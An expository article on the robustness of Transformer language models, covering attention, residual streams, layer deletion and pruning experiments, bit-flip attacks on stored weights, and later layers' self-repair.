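# Robustness of the Transformer architecture: attention, redundancy and targeted attacks

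## The claim, and the parts of a Transformer it concerns

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence or an image cut into patches, through a stack of layers that share one design. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced it, and nearly all current large language models (LLMs) are Transformers. A model's robustness is how well it keeps working when its input or the model itself changes.

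Transformers are highly robust by one test. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from eight language models, or swapped neighboring layers, without retraining. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, although changing the first layer was catastrophic. One layer of the largest model holds roughly 200 million weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network computes. Robustness is close to nil by another test, in which Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *AttentionBreaker*, wrecked an eight-billion-weight model by changing three of the roughly 64 billion bits that store it.

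Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, offer a summary that seems to cover both facts. Redundancy, they write, "might offer some baseline resilience compared to older architectures", but targeted attacks can overcome it, and greater depth can disrupt attention, the operation that moves information between tokens. That is really three claims:

- Redundancy gives Transformers some resilience, and more of it than older architectures had.
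- Targeted attacks overcome this resilience.
- Adding layers disrupts the attention mechanism.

Kumar and Mishra give one reference for the statement about resilience and attacks, the paper by Das and colleagues, which they list under its earlier title, *GenBFA*. The paper supports the part about attacks well enough, but showing that a model breaks is odd evidence that it was resilient to begin with. They give no reference for the sentence about depth. Its wording closely matches the abstract of *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (2025), in which Ma and colleagues write that "layer expansion frequently disrupts attention mechanisms". Kumar and Mishra cite that paper in the next item of their list, on compression, so it is probably the source here too.

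If it is, the survey has changed the meaning slightly. Ma and colleagues are concerned with existing models that engineers modify for deployment, whereas the survey's phrase, "expanding model depth", could equally describe a deeper model trained from scratch. The distinction matters because Lad and colleagues found that models with more layers were better at tolerating layer deletions and swaps.

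### What one layer does

The model receives its input as tokens, which are pieces of words or patches of an image. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and every layer then adds to that vector. The running vector is called the residual stream, and $x_l$ is its value as it enters layer $l$.

A layer has an attention part and an MLP part (the letters stand for "multilayer perceptron"). Attention comes first in most models, and it is the only step in which tokens exchange information. It goes as follows:

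1. The layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value for that token.
2. For a given token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in view. In a model that generates text, these are the token itself and the ones before it. Each dot product is a score.
3. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector.
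4. It applies the softmax function, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total. The results are positive weights that add up to one.
5. It averages the values, using those weights.

With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

$$\operatorname{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

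The division in step 3 keeps typical scores from growing with $d_k$. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean zero and variance one, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so typical unscaled scores grow like $\sqrt{d_k}$. At $d_k=128$ that is about 11, and softmax turns a gap of 11 between two scores into a ratio of about 60,000 to one between their weights. Without the scaling, a single token would often get nearly all the weight. Vaswani and colleagues motivate the scaling with earlier results in which unscaled dot-product attention performed worse than a rival method when $d_k$ was large.

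Two properties of softmax affect robustness. The attention weights add up to one, so whatever one token gains, the others lose. Softmax also exponentiates the scores, so a moderate change in one score can shift a lot of weight. For example, raising a token's score by 5 multiplies its weight relative to the others by almost 150.

A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, each with its own smaller query, key and value matrices. Each one is an attention head. The layer joins the outputs of its $h$ heads end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, $W^O$, a step that *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) writes compactly as the first half of this equation:

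$$\mathrm{MHA}=\mathrm{Concat}(\mathrm{head}_1,\dots,\mathrm{head}_h)\,W^O=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\mathrm{head}_i\,W^O_i .$$

The second half is the same computation with $W^O$ split into $h$ blocks of rows, one per head. In this form, the heads' contributions are added together, so removing a head removes one term from the sum and leaves that layer's other terms unchanged.

The MLP transforms each token separately. In its basic form, it multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every component, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Before each attention or MLP part, most current models apply layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of the vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Some models skip the subtraction. The normalized result depends on the proportions among the vector's components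 but not on its overall length, so multiplying the residual stream by ten leaves the next part's output practically unchanged.

### The final vector as a sum

Let $f_l$ stand for everything that layer $l$ computes: normalization, attention and MLP together. The layer adds its output to the vector it received,

$$x_{l+1}=x_l+f_l(x_l).$$

(The attention inside $f_l$ also draws on the vectors of other tokens, which the notation leaves out.) Models differ in the details. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the MLP works on the stream after attention has added to it, whereas in the Pythia models, a family built for research, the two parts run side by side on the same input. In both designs the layer's net effect is an addition. Applying the rule through all $L$ layers, numbered from 0, gives

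$$x_L=x_0+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}f_l(x_l).$$

The final vector is the input vector plus the outputs of all the layers. This is exact for models that normalize before each part, but only roughly true for the original 2017 design, which normalized after each addition and so rescaled the running total.

Now delete layer $k$. The final vector becomes

$$x'_L=x_0+\sum_{l<k}f_l(x_l)+\sum_{l>k}f_l(x'_l).$$

The term $f_k(x_k)$ is gone, which is the direct effect. Every later layer also receives a slightly different input $x'_l$, so its output changes too, which is the indirect effect. We can't tell from the algebra whether the indirect effect makes the damage worse or partly repairs it.

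In a network without the additions, $x_{l+1}=f_l(x_l)$, so deleting a layer gives the next layer a kind of vector that never occurred in training. Lad and colleagues suspect that residual connections (the "$x_l\,+$" in the update) explain part of the robustness they measured. On their hypothesis, training builds something like an ensemble of many shallow paths through the network, and no single path is indispensable. Residual connections alone don't guarantee this, because removing a term from the sum does little harm only if the term was small, the output hardly depended on it, or other terms carry or can supply the same information. Whether any of these conditions holds is an empirical question, and the answer can differ from layer to layer.

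### Measuring the damage

After the last layer, a language model normalizes $x_L$, multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, and applies softmax to get a probability for each possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability the model assigns to the actual next tokens, so a perplexity of 12 corresponds to about the same uncertainty as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. MMLU accuracy is the share of correct answers on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, an exam of four-option questions in 57 subjects, on which random guessing scores about 25%.

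A model can perform badly on tasks even when its perplexity is normal. *SilentStriker* (2025) presents an attack on stored weights designed to ruin task performance without raising perplexity much, because the gibberish that earlier attacks produced is easy to notice.

In their layer experiments, Lad and colleagues measure how often the altered model's top choice for the next token matches the intact model's. This measures agreement with the intact model rather than accuracy, and it applies to one token at a time. If disagreements were independent across tokens, 95% agreement would leave about 36% of twenty-token continuations unchanged, though a changed continuation can be just as good.

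### Kinds of perturbation

A claim that a Transformer is "robust" is too vague unless it specifies what was changed and how the change was chosen. The change can be to the input, the stored weights, or the layer structure. It can be random, used loosely here to mean chosen without considering its effect on the model, or it can be chosen to do the most damage for its size.

| What changes | At random | To do harm |
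|---|---|---|
| Input | Typing errors, camera noise, blur | Pixel changes computed to cause a wrong label |
| Stored weights | Chance memory faults | A few bits found by a search for the most damaging ones |
| Layer structure | Loss of a layer, whichever it happens to be | Loss of the layer the model can least spare |

The word "targeted" can mislead here because bit-flip research uses it to describe an attack's effect, not how its bits are chosen. As *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) explains, the field calls an attack "untargeted" if it degrades the model in general and "targeted" if it forces particular outputs on particular inputs. Both kinds use carefully selected bits, so both belong in the right-hand column. The attack by Das and colleagues is untargeted in this sense, even though it selects which bits to flip.

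Some changes fit neither column. Engineers who prune a model to make it cheaper to run look for the layers whose removal does the least harm, so their results are near the best case and will tend to overstate the model's robustness if read as evidence about chance damage. People who add layers usually want a better model, and any harm is a side effect.

A result from one column doesn't carry over to the other, because random trials estimate average damage while an attacker looks for the maximum. *Invisible Hands* (2025) reports that randomly corrupted bits did not disrupt LLM performance, and then describes a method for finding the bits that do. Both findings can hold if such bits are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of a model's 64 billion bits were each fatal on their own. A million random flips would hit at least one of them less than 2% of the time, but an attacker who knew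 where they were would need only one flip.

Surviving an attack is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the attack's search may have been poor. *SBFA* (2025) describes an earlier attempt that flipped only the sign bits of weights, which LLMs tolerated fairly well. *SBFA* used a different search and a wider choice of bits, and reports that a single flip is enough to break an LLM.

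Moving between rows is no safer, as the sum above shows. Deleting layer $k$ directly removes $f_k(x_k)$, so the direct loss is never larger than what that layer normally contributes. A corrupted weight leaves the layer in place but makes its contribution wrong, possibly by an enormous amount. *Forget and Rewire* (Nazari, Mohammadi Makrani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the weight 0.34375 in 32-bit floating point. Flipping one bit of its fractional part changes it to 0.359375, which hardly matters. Flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes it to $1.375\times2^{126}$, or about $10^{38}$. If a number like that reaches the residual stream, one term of the sum is far larger than the rest, and the next normalization shrinks the rest to almost nothing (assuming the arithmetic doesn't overflow first). Spare copies of the lost information in other layers can make up for a missing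 term, but there is no obvious way for them to offset one this large.

This can't fully explain the three-bit collapse, because the model in that experiment stored its weights as 8-bit integers, where a flip moves a weight by at most about half its range. The position of the flipped weights in the network presumably matters a great deal.

A change to the input passes through intact weights and affects only that input, while a corrupted weight stays in place for every input that follows. Robustness can also differ between kinds of input change. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared image Transformers with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the older standard for images. Once the training recipes were comparable, Transformers were no better at withstanding images altered by an attacker, but they still did better on unusual or corrupted images.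 Neither finding bears on memory faults.

Kumar and Mishra define robustness as covering "variations in inputs, contexts, or underlying data distributions". *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of the architecture's failure modes, also organizes its treatment of robustness around shifted data and adversarial conditions. But the evidence Kumar and Mishra cite for the limits of resilience comes from the weights row. A fair test of whether attacks overcome a baseline resilience has to stay within one row, for example by comparing random bit flips with chosen ones in the same stored weights, or an arbitrary layer with the worst possible one. Because the claim includes the phrase "compared to older architectures", the same test is also needed on an older architecture.

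## Removing, swapping and skipping layers

The best evidence that Transformers have some baseline resilience comes from experiments that delete or rearrange whole layers. Many of these experiments began as attempts to reduce the computation needed to run models. *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (2020) reports tests on the BERT family, early Transformers that analyze text rather than generate it. Models that lost the top half of their layers and were then fine-tuned, meaning briefly trained further on each task, scored only 0.89 to 2.91 points lower on average. This result is hard to interpret because the remaining layers may have relearned during fine-tuning what the lost ones did.

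In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) removed one layer at a time from trained vision Transformers, which classify images, without retraining them. The residual stream passed unchanged through the place where the layer had been. Removing any single layer except the first caused little loss of accuracy. They then removed several layers at once, testing 25 random sets for each number of layers and always keeping the first. Accuracy declined gradually as more layers were removed. Larger models were more robust, but models trained on more images were less so, perhaps because they make fuller use of their layers. If so, part of this apparent robustness is spare capacity that more training would use up. The paper notes that residual convolutional networks had already shown the same tolerance of losing a layer.

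Lad and colleagues applied the method to text-generating models, running four sizes of GPT-2 and four of Pythia on a million tokens similar to their training data. Without its first layer, a model spreads its predictions over a great many tokens rather than getting stuck on one, so the predictions carry little information. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, the step that turns a token into a vector, and that without it every later layer receives vectors unlike those it received in training. In Pythia, swapping the last two layers does about as much harm as removing the first, while GPT-2's predictions mostly stay the same after the swap. Between the two ends of the stack, swapping two adjacent layers does less harm than deleting one.

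GPT-2 tolerated these changes better than Pythia, and Lad and colleagues suspect two reasons. A GPT-2 layer has fewer weights, so deleting one removes less. GPT-2 was also trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step and so discourages reliance on any one of them. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) supports the second reason with results on a related technique, layer dropout, which skips whole layers at random during training. This makes a model more tolerant of losing layers later. The paper also reports that dropout has largely disappeared from the training of large language models, so GPT-2's tolerance may be a poor guide to current models.

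### Running layers in the wrong order

A swap of two neighbors disturbs the order only slightly. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, went much further, mostly with Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. They left the first and last few layers in place and tried several things with the stretch in between:

- skipping it
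- running its layers in reverse or in random order
- running its layers in parallel, so that all receive the same input, and averaging the results
- replacing every layer in it with a copy of the central one.

Of these changes, running the layers in random order did the least damage, followed by reversing their order, running them in parallel and skipping them. Replacing layers with copies of the central layer was by far the worst, and performance soon fell to chance.

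A middle layer evidently remains useful when its input comes from the wrong neighbor, since the model does better with its middle layers out of order than without them. This cannot be because the middle layers all do the same thing, since the copies would then have worked as well as the originals. Instead, the model did worse with the copies than with the layers skipped. Skipping layers only removes terms from the sum in the previous section, whereas copying replaces them with wrong ones.

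To see why order can matter so little, take two neighboring layers with input $x$. In sequence they produce

$$x+f_k(x)+f_{k+1}\big(x+f_k(x)\big),$$

and in parallel, with their outputs added, they produce

$$x+f_k(x)+f_{k+1}(x).$$

The two expressions differ only in the last term. The difference is small if layer $k+1$ responds weakly to what layer $k$ has just added. If layer $k$ also responds weakly to what layer $k+1$ adds, swapping the two layers is nearly harmless as well.

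Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, used this approximation to speed up Llama 2 7B. They grouped layers 4 to 29 into neighboring pairs and ran the two layers of each pair in parallel. This cut the number of sequential steps from 32 to 19 and raised perplexity on their text sample from 6.2 to 9.1. Shuffling layers 15 to 25 also gave 9.1, and running layers 17 to 27 all in parallel gave 9.3. Triplets worked less well than pairs, which suggests that the approximation gets worse as more layers run without each other's output. They call the effect of shuffling "surprisingly low", which is fair compared with collapse, but a rise from 6.2 to 9.1 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token fell by about a third.

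Some tasks depend on the order of the layers much more than others. When Sun and colleagues ran the middle layers in parallel, scores on most benchmarks declined gradually, but scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, fell faster. Math and abstract reasoning scores also fell fastest under most of the other changes. Sun and colleagues suggest that a single pass through the layers includes some reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

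### Removing a quarter or half of the layers

Two papers from 2024 asked how many layers a language model can lose altogether. Both chose the layers to remove by how little each one changes the residual stream. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call their measure Block Influence:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x_l\cdot x_{l+1}}{\lVert x_l\rVert\,\lVert x_{l+1}\rVert}\right].$$

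The fraction is the cosine similarity of the layer's input and output, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and the average runs over tokens in a sample of text. A layer that barely changes the vector's direction scores near zero. Men and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring layers, about 27% of Llama 2 7B, without retraining, and the model's MMLU accuracy fell from 45.4% to 44.0%.

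Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed a contiguous block of $n$ layers, choosing the block whose input and output differed by the smallest angle. They reasoned that if $x_{l+n}=x_l+\epsilon$ with $\epsilon$ small, the layer after the gap can take $x_l$ as its input with little change. They expected deeper layers to be safer to remove because an error introduced early passes through more layers. The smallest angles were in the deeper part of the stack, excluding the last layer. After removing the block, they "healed" the model by fine-tuning it briefly on web text.

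MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to chance. The drop came at 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Microsoft's Phi-2 and about 20% in Alibaba's Qwen models. Of these, only the Llama 2 family fits the often-quoted figure of half the layers. Healing only slightly changed where the drop occurred.

Other measures in the same two papers show more damage. Gromov and colleagues found that the healed models' next-token loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose steadily with every layer removed, with no jump where MMLU collapsed. The removed layers contributed something that MMLU doesn't measure. When Men and colleagues shortened Llama 2 7B, it kept nearly all of its MMLU accuracy, but its score on a summarization benchmark fell from 19.4 to 0.67. The score of Baichuan2-7B, a Chinese model of similar size, fell from 20.8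 to 0.04. Llama 2 13B's score fell only from 23.5 to 17.6, so removing layers doesn't always cause such a collapse.

Papers in this area often report the share of performance that a model retains (86% for the shortened Llama 2 7B). These figures need care because they usually don't account for guessing. A model that picked MMLU answers at random would score 25%, which is 55% of an original score of 45.4%.

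### Attention parts and MLPs

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, removed attention parts and MLPs separately, which is less crude than removing whole layers. As before, they chose those with the lowest cosine-based scores and did not retrain the model. Their results for Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers, are averages over eight benchmarks, on which the intact model scores 73.9.

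| Number removed | Attention only | MLP only | Whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 67.7 |
| 16 | 73.8 | 65.9 | 54.4 |
| 32 | 73.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 |
| 40 | 71.5 | – | – |
| 48 | 66.9 | – | – |

Removing 32 attention parts barely changed the model's performance, whereas removing 32 MLPs lowered it by 18 points. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports the same contrast in the smaller Llama 2 models, where removing a third of the attention parts from the 13B version lowered average performance by 1.8%. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the updated version of the first study, reports a 1.8% drop in performance for Llama 3 70B with half of its attention parts removed.

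He and colleagues attribute this to three features that keep attention's updates small. Attention weights concentrate on a few tokens, the vectors of different tokens have grown so alike that averaging them changes little, and attention's output is small compared with the residual stream. They also find the redundancy in randomly initialized models. "Redundancy" is therefore a doubtful word for it, because an untrained model does no useful work that its attention parts could duplicate. More likely, the architecture itself keeps attention's updates small, and a score based on update size reflects this.

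Smaller models tolerate less removal. In He and colleagues' 2024 tables, Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, averages 67.6 intact and 65.8 without 12 of its attention parts, but 55.4 without 16 and 38.6 without 20. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that the closely related Llama 3.1 8B kept over 95% of its performance without 12 attention parts. *DeltaLLM* (2025) applied He and colleagues' method for removing both kinds of part to the small models Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.2, and found larger losses than the original study found at 70B. The averages also understate the damage to these models. Without 16 attention parts, Llama 3 8B keeps 82% of its average score, but its MMLU accuracy falls from 65.5% to 38.2%, which leaves a third of its margin over guessing.

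Attention is not easier to remove than MLPs in every Transformer. In the vision models of Bhojanapalli and colleagues, removing attention parts hurt more than removing the same number of MLPs. *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) also found that removing MLPs did less damage in language models, among them Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, that had been further trained to turn a text into a single vector for search. Other researchers had pruned the same pretrained models with the opposite result. Since the architecture is the same, the difference must come from the task and the further training.

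Vision models also tolerate having parts removed. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) removed up to 40 attention and MLP parts from the image model DINOv2, using scores to choose the mix, with no drop in average accuracy. When whole layers were removed instead, accuracy began to fall at eight layers.

### Where in the stack attention matters

Language models tend to need attention in their early layers and much less later. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, showed this by replacing the vectors of all tokens except the current one with random vectors of the same length at a chosen layer, then running the layers above as usual. On a quiz of 194 capital cities, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B answered as accurately as before when the replacement was made in roughly the top 30% of the layers. They did little better than chance when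 it was made before a certain critical layer. In a milder test, the researchers froze the earlier tokens' vectors from some layer upward, so that attention in the higher layers used the old versions. This made hardly any difference in the top half of the layers.

They also replaced the vectors for "Italy" with those for "France" from a second prompt while a model processed "What is the capital of Italy?" The answer changed to Paris when they did this in the lower two thirds of the layers, but stayed Rome when they did it in the top third. By then, the final token's own vector already held the information the model needed to answer.

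Ben-Artzy and Schwartz interpret these results as evidence of two phases, in which a model first gathers information from earlier tokens and then processes it within the current token. Consistent with this, Lad and colleagues found that attention's output is largest relative to the MLP's in the first few layers, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that blocking attention between image patches in some layers of vision models did significant damage when those layers were at the start of the network and relatively little when they were at the end.

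The pattern has exceptions. On a reading-comprehension test, Mistral 7B needed nearly all its layers undisturbed. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz tested the math model Llemma 7B on sums of single-digit numbers, random vectors were harmless only in the top 10% of the layers. When they instead skipped attention from a given layer upward, accuracy fell to chance no matter how late they started. They suggest that the model keeps using attention to the end because every token in a sum matters to the answer.

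Whether attention is a point of failure therefore depends on which unit is removed. A language model needs some attention, because without any it would have to predict each token from only the one before it. A large language model can usually do without any one attention part in its upper half, but a single head within one can be critical. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed heads one at a time from the last layer of Qwen3-8B. Most removals lowered the GSM8K score little or not at all, but a few lowered it by about 60 percentage points.

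Almost all of these experiments delete attention or feed it noise, and neither resembles an attack. The Italy experiment comes closer because it used valid vectors for the wrong country, "France", and below the critical depth attention passed them on just as it would have passed on the right ones. A model's tolerance of missing or noisy attention is very weak evidence of how it behaves when attention works normally on misleading content.

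### Small updates can matter

A part is strictly redundant if the model can lose it with little harm *because* other parts already do its work or can take it over. Removal experiments measure only how much harm the loss does. A removal can also look harmless because the layer contributed little, or because the test didn't depend on what it contributed.

ShortGPT, Gromov and colleagues, and He and colleagues all assume that a layer which hardly changes the direction of the residual stream is unimportant. This assumption could fail. Suppose the stream's vector has length 100 and a layer adds a component of length 5 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity of input and output is then about 0.9988, so the layer's Block Influence is about 0.001. If a later layer reads that component and amplifies it, the final prediction may depend on it entirely.

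Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that for any set of distinct labeled inputs and any $\epsilon>0$, however small, there is a Transformer whose lowest-scoring layer has a score of exactly $\epsilon$ and that classifies every input correctly with that layer but every input incorrectly without it. The construction needs later layers that amplify the layer's small update. It also needs directions in the residual stream that don't affect the answer, so that the other layers can get high scores by making large changes there.

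The theorem shows only that such models can exist, so Hinostroza and colleagues also measured how well the score predicts damage in real models. They removed each of the 28 middle layers of Mistral, Pythia and OLMo (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) in turn and tested on ten datasets. The correlation between score and damage had a magnitude of 0.46 in Pythia, 0.23 in Mistral and 0.15 in OLMo. Squaring these values shows that the score accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in damage. OLMo's layer 16 had a low score and is in the middle of the stack, where layers are supposed to be expendable. Yet without it the model lost 66% of its accuracy on average and did no better than guessing on a set of hard science questions.

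Their alternative is to remove the layer and see what happens. If $A$ is the intact model's accuracy on a task, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer $l$, and $r$ the accuracy of guessing, then the layer's relevance is

$$1-\frac{\max(A_{-l}-r,\,0)}{A-r}.$$

Researchers removed the least relevant layer from Llama 3 8B, measured the relevance of the remaining layers again, and repeated this until 25% of the model was gone. The pruned model averaged 67.5 across eight benchmarks, compared with 70.0 for the intact model and 59.5 when they used cosine similarity to choose which layers to remove. If anything, the older studies had underestimated how many layers a model can lose.

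However, in that comparison the method chose a different set of layers for each benchmark. With a single set for all eight, the average was 65.0. A layer that is not needed for one task may be important for another: removing OLMo's layer 14 lowered performance by about 41% on a math dataset and 1% on a programming dataset. A test on the programming data alone would make the layer look redundant, when in fact that task made little use of it. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three model families and seven ways of searching for removable layers. It finds that different objectives lead to qualitatively different choices, and suggests that there may be no universal ranking of layers.

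Results obtained after retraining are weaker evidence still. Once Hinostroza and colleagues healed their shortened models, the choice of layers hardly mattered at 25% removal, and even a random choice was competitive. A healed model's score reflects how easily the remaining layers can learn to do without the missing ones, as well as what they could already do. (At 50% removal the choice mattered again. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the healed models averaged 42 with the accuracy-based choice, 31 with cosine similarity and 21 with a random one.)

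### Layers that can stand in for each other

A more direct test of redundancy is to ask whether one layer can do another's job. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compares two versions of this test that researchers often run together. In a replacement, a copy of layer $j$ takes the place of layer $i$, so layer $i$'s own computation is lost. In an interchange, the two layers trade places, and both still run. Garcia measures the effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the intact model's next-token probabilities $p$ and the altered model's, which is zero if the two are identical:

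$$d_{\text{repl}}(i,j)=\max\big(\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftarrow j}),\ \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{j\leftarrow i})\big),\qquad d_{\text{inter}}(i,j)=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{i\leftrightarrow j}).$$

A low replacement distance means the layers can substitute for each other, while a low interchange distance means only that their order hardly matters.

The choice of test can change which layers look safe to remove. Garcia used each distance to choose three layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, which had a perplexity of 12.09. Deleting the layers chosen by interchange raised perplexity to 13.35 (about 10%), while deleting those chosen by replacement raised it to 17.94 (about 48%). In Llama 3.1 8B, the two distances led to different choices of layers but similar increases, 40% and 39%. Deleting the layers chosen by Block Influence (2, 3 and 5) raised that model's perplexity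 from 8.31 to 48.98, whereas deleting three random layers raised it to 11.66.

A layer can be called "redundant" because another layer can replace it or because the model works almost as well without it, and Garcia's figures show that a layer can have one property without the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of the 31 pairs of neighboring layers have a replacement distance below 0.05, which Garcia counts as functionally interchangeable on the test text. In Qwen3-8B, no pair gets below 0.10. Yet the safest single removal that Garcia found raised Llama's perplexity by 9% and Qwen's by less than 3%. Removing a layer can do harm even when it has a good substitute, because the substitute would supply roughly the right update and an empty slot supplies none. Qwen's result shows that a layer without a close substitute can still be removed with little harm.

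Garcia replaced one layer of Llama 3.1 at a time and found low replacement distances. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun and colleagues replaced a whole stretch of layers in an older model with copies of one layer, and the results were catastrophic. These findings are compatible because small errors from single replacements can add up, and a stretch of identical layers also loses whatever the originals did differently.

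### Choosing an answer and writing one

How a benchmark is scored can also hide damage. Many of the tests above are multiple-choice and are usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options. Song and colleagues ran MMLU on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B with one layer removed at a time. Only the first few layers seemed to matter when they scored by probability, but removing middle and deep layers also caused substantial drops when the model had to write out its answer. The likely reason is that a written answer can go wrong at any token and small disagreements add up over a long continuation, while probability scoring only needs the right option to come out ahead once.

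The effect is clearest in reasoning tasks, because models usually have to write out the steps. On GSM8K, removing any one of several layers from Qwen3-8B, including layers 6, 23 and 35, greatly reduced accuracy, by more than 50 percentage points at worst. Gromov and colleagues had already found that any amount of pruning harmed GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, and concluded that deep layers are important for reasoning. Hinostroza and colleagues dispute this. They found that, when layers are chosen for removal by their effect on accuracy, Llama 3 8B keeps over 75% accuracy on HellaSwag without 22% of its layers and loses little on GSM8K without two. These findings can be reconciled, because some deep layers are essential for written math and others aren't, and cosine similarity is a poor way to identify the essential ones.

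The evidence on retrieval is more mixed. Song and colleagues gave models a list of keys and values and asked for the value for a given key. Removing one of the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered its accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while removing a later one had almost no effect. The first-generation LLaMA 7B also did noticeably worse without layer 8 or layer 10, in the middle of the stack. These tests used probability scoring, so they may understate how much removing a layer would harm written answers.

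### Chance removals and bad ones

Garcia's experiments on Qwen3-8B come close to fairly comparing the loss of an arbitrary layer with the loss of the worst one. Deleting layer 17, the safest choice that the selection methods found, raised perplexity from 12.09 to 12.42. Deleting layer 10, chosen at random, raised it to 12.91, and deleting layer 6 raised it to 21.07. Garcia didn't report every layer, and losing the first would probably be worse still. But the results show that an average over layers can hide one whose removal does serious damage. Layer 6 is also among the layers whose loss ruined performance on GSM8K in Song and colleagues' experiments. Like layer 16 in OLMo, it is at neither end of the stack, so sparing the ends isn't enough to make a removal safe.

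The effects of removing layers also interact. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing one layer can raise or lower the importance of another. In GPT-2 Medium, Garcia found that deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, a total of 17%, while deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%. Garcia's explanation is that each deletion disturbs the inputs of the remaining layers, so the errors compound. Another possibility is that the three layers had been partly compensating for one another, and deleting them all removed that compensation. Only compensation of this kind would be redundancy in the strict sense, and perplexity alone can't distinguish it from compounding errors. Telling them apart requires examining what the later layers do after the deletions.

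## How later layers compensate for damage, and where this stops

Deleting a component of a Transformer changes what later layers do, and these changes can make up for the loss or add to it. Researchers can tell which happens by tracking what each component contributes to the prediction. Later layers often make up for part of the loss, but much of this compensation doesn't come from a backup component taking over. The compensation depends on where the damage is, on the text and apparently on the size of the model.

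### Self-repair, step by step

The measurements use logits, the scores a model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary before the final softmax. With the scale of the last normalization fixed, each logit is a sum, just as the final vector is, with one term for every attention head and MLP. A component's term is its direct effect on that token. A typical experiment goes as follows:

1. Researchers run the model on a text and record every component's direct effect on one token, usually the correct or most likely next one.
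2. They run it again with one component's output replaced by its output on an unrelated text. The replacement is realistic in size but carries the wrong information.
3. That component's direct effect (DE) falls to about zero.
4. Later components read the altered residual stream, so their outputs and direct effects change as well.
5. The researchers compare the change in the logit with the direct effect that the component lost.

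Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}.$$

If a head contributed 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have restored 0.3. If the logit fell by more than 0.5, the restored amount would be negative, meaning that later components had made the damage worse.

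McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a 32-layer language model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one attention part or MLP at a time. In one example, when they removed the attention part of layer 18, the attention part of layer 20 contributed much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew lost heads. The other attention parts hardly changed. Many late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's top choice, lowered it less after the removal.

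In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The study also reports that the size of the loss explained 92% of the variation in the later layers' response at layer 23. This figure measures how predictable the repair was, not how much of the loss was repaired. Nearly all the response at layer 23 came from MLPs lowering the top logit less than usual.

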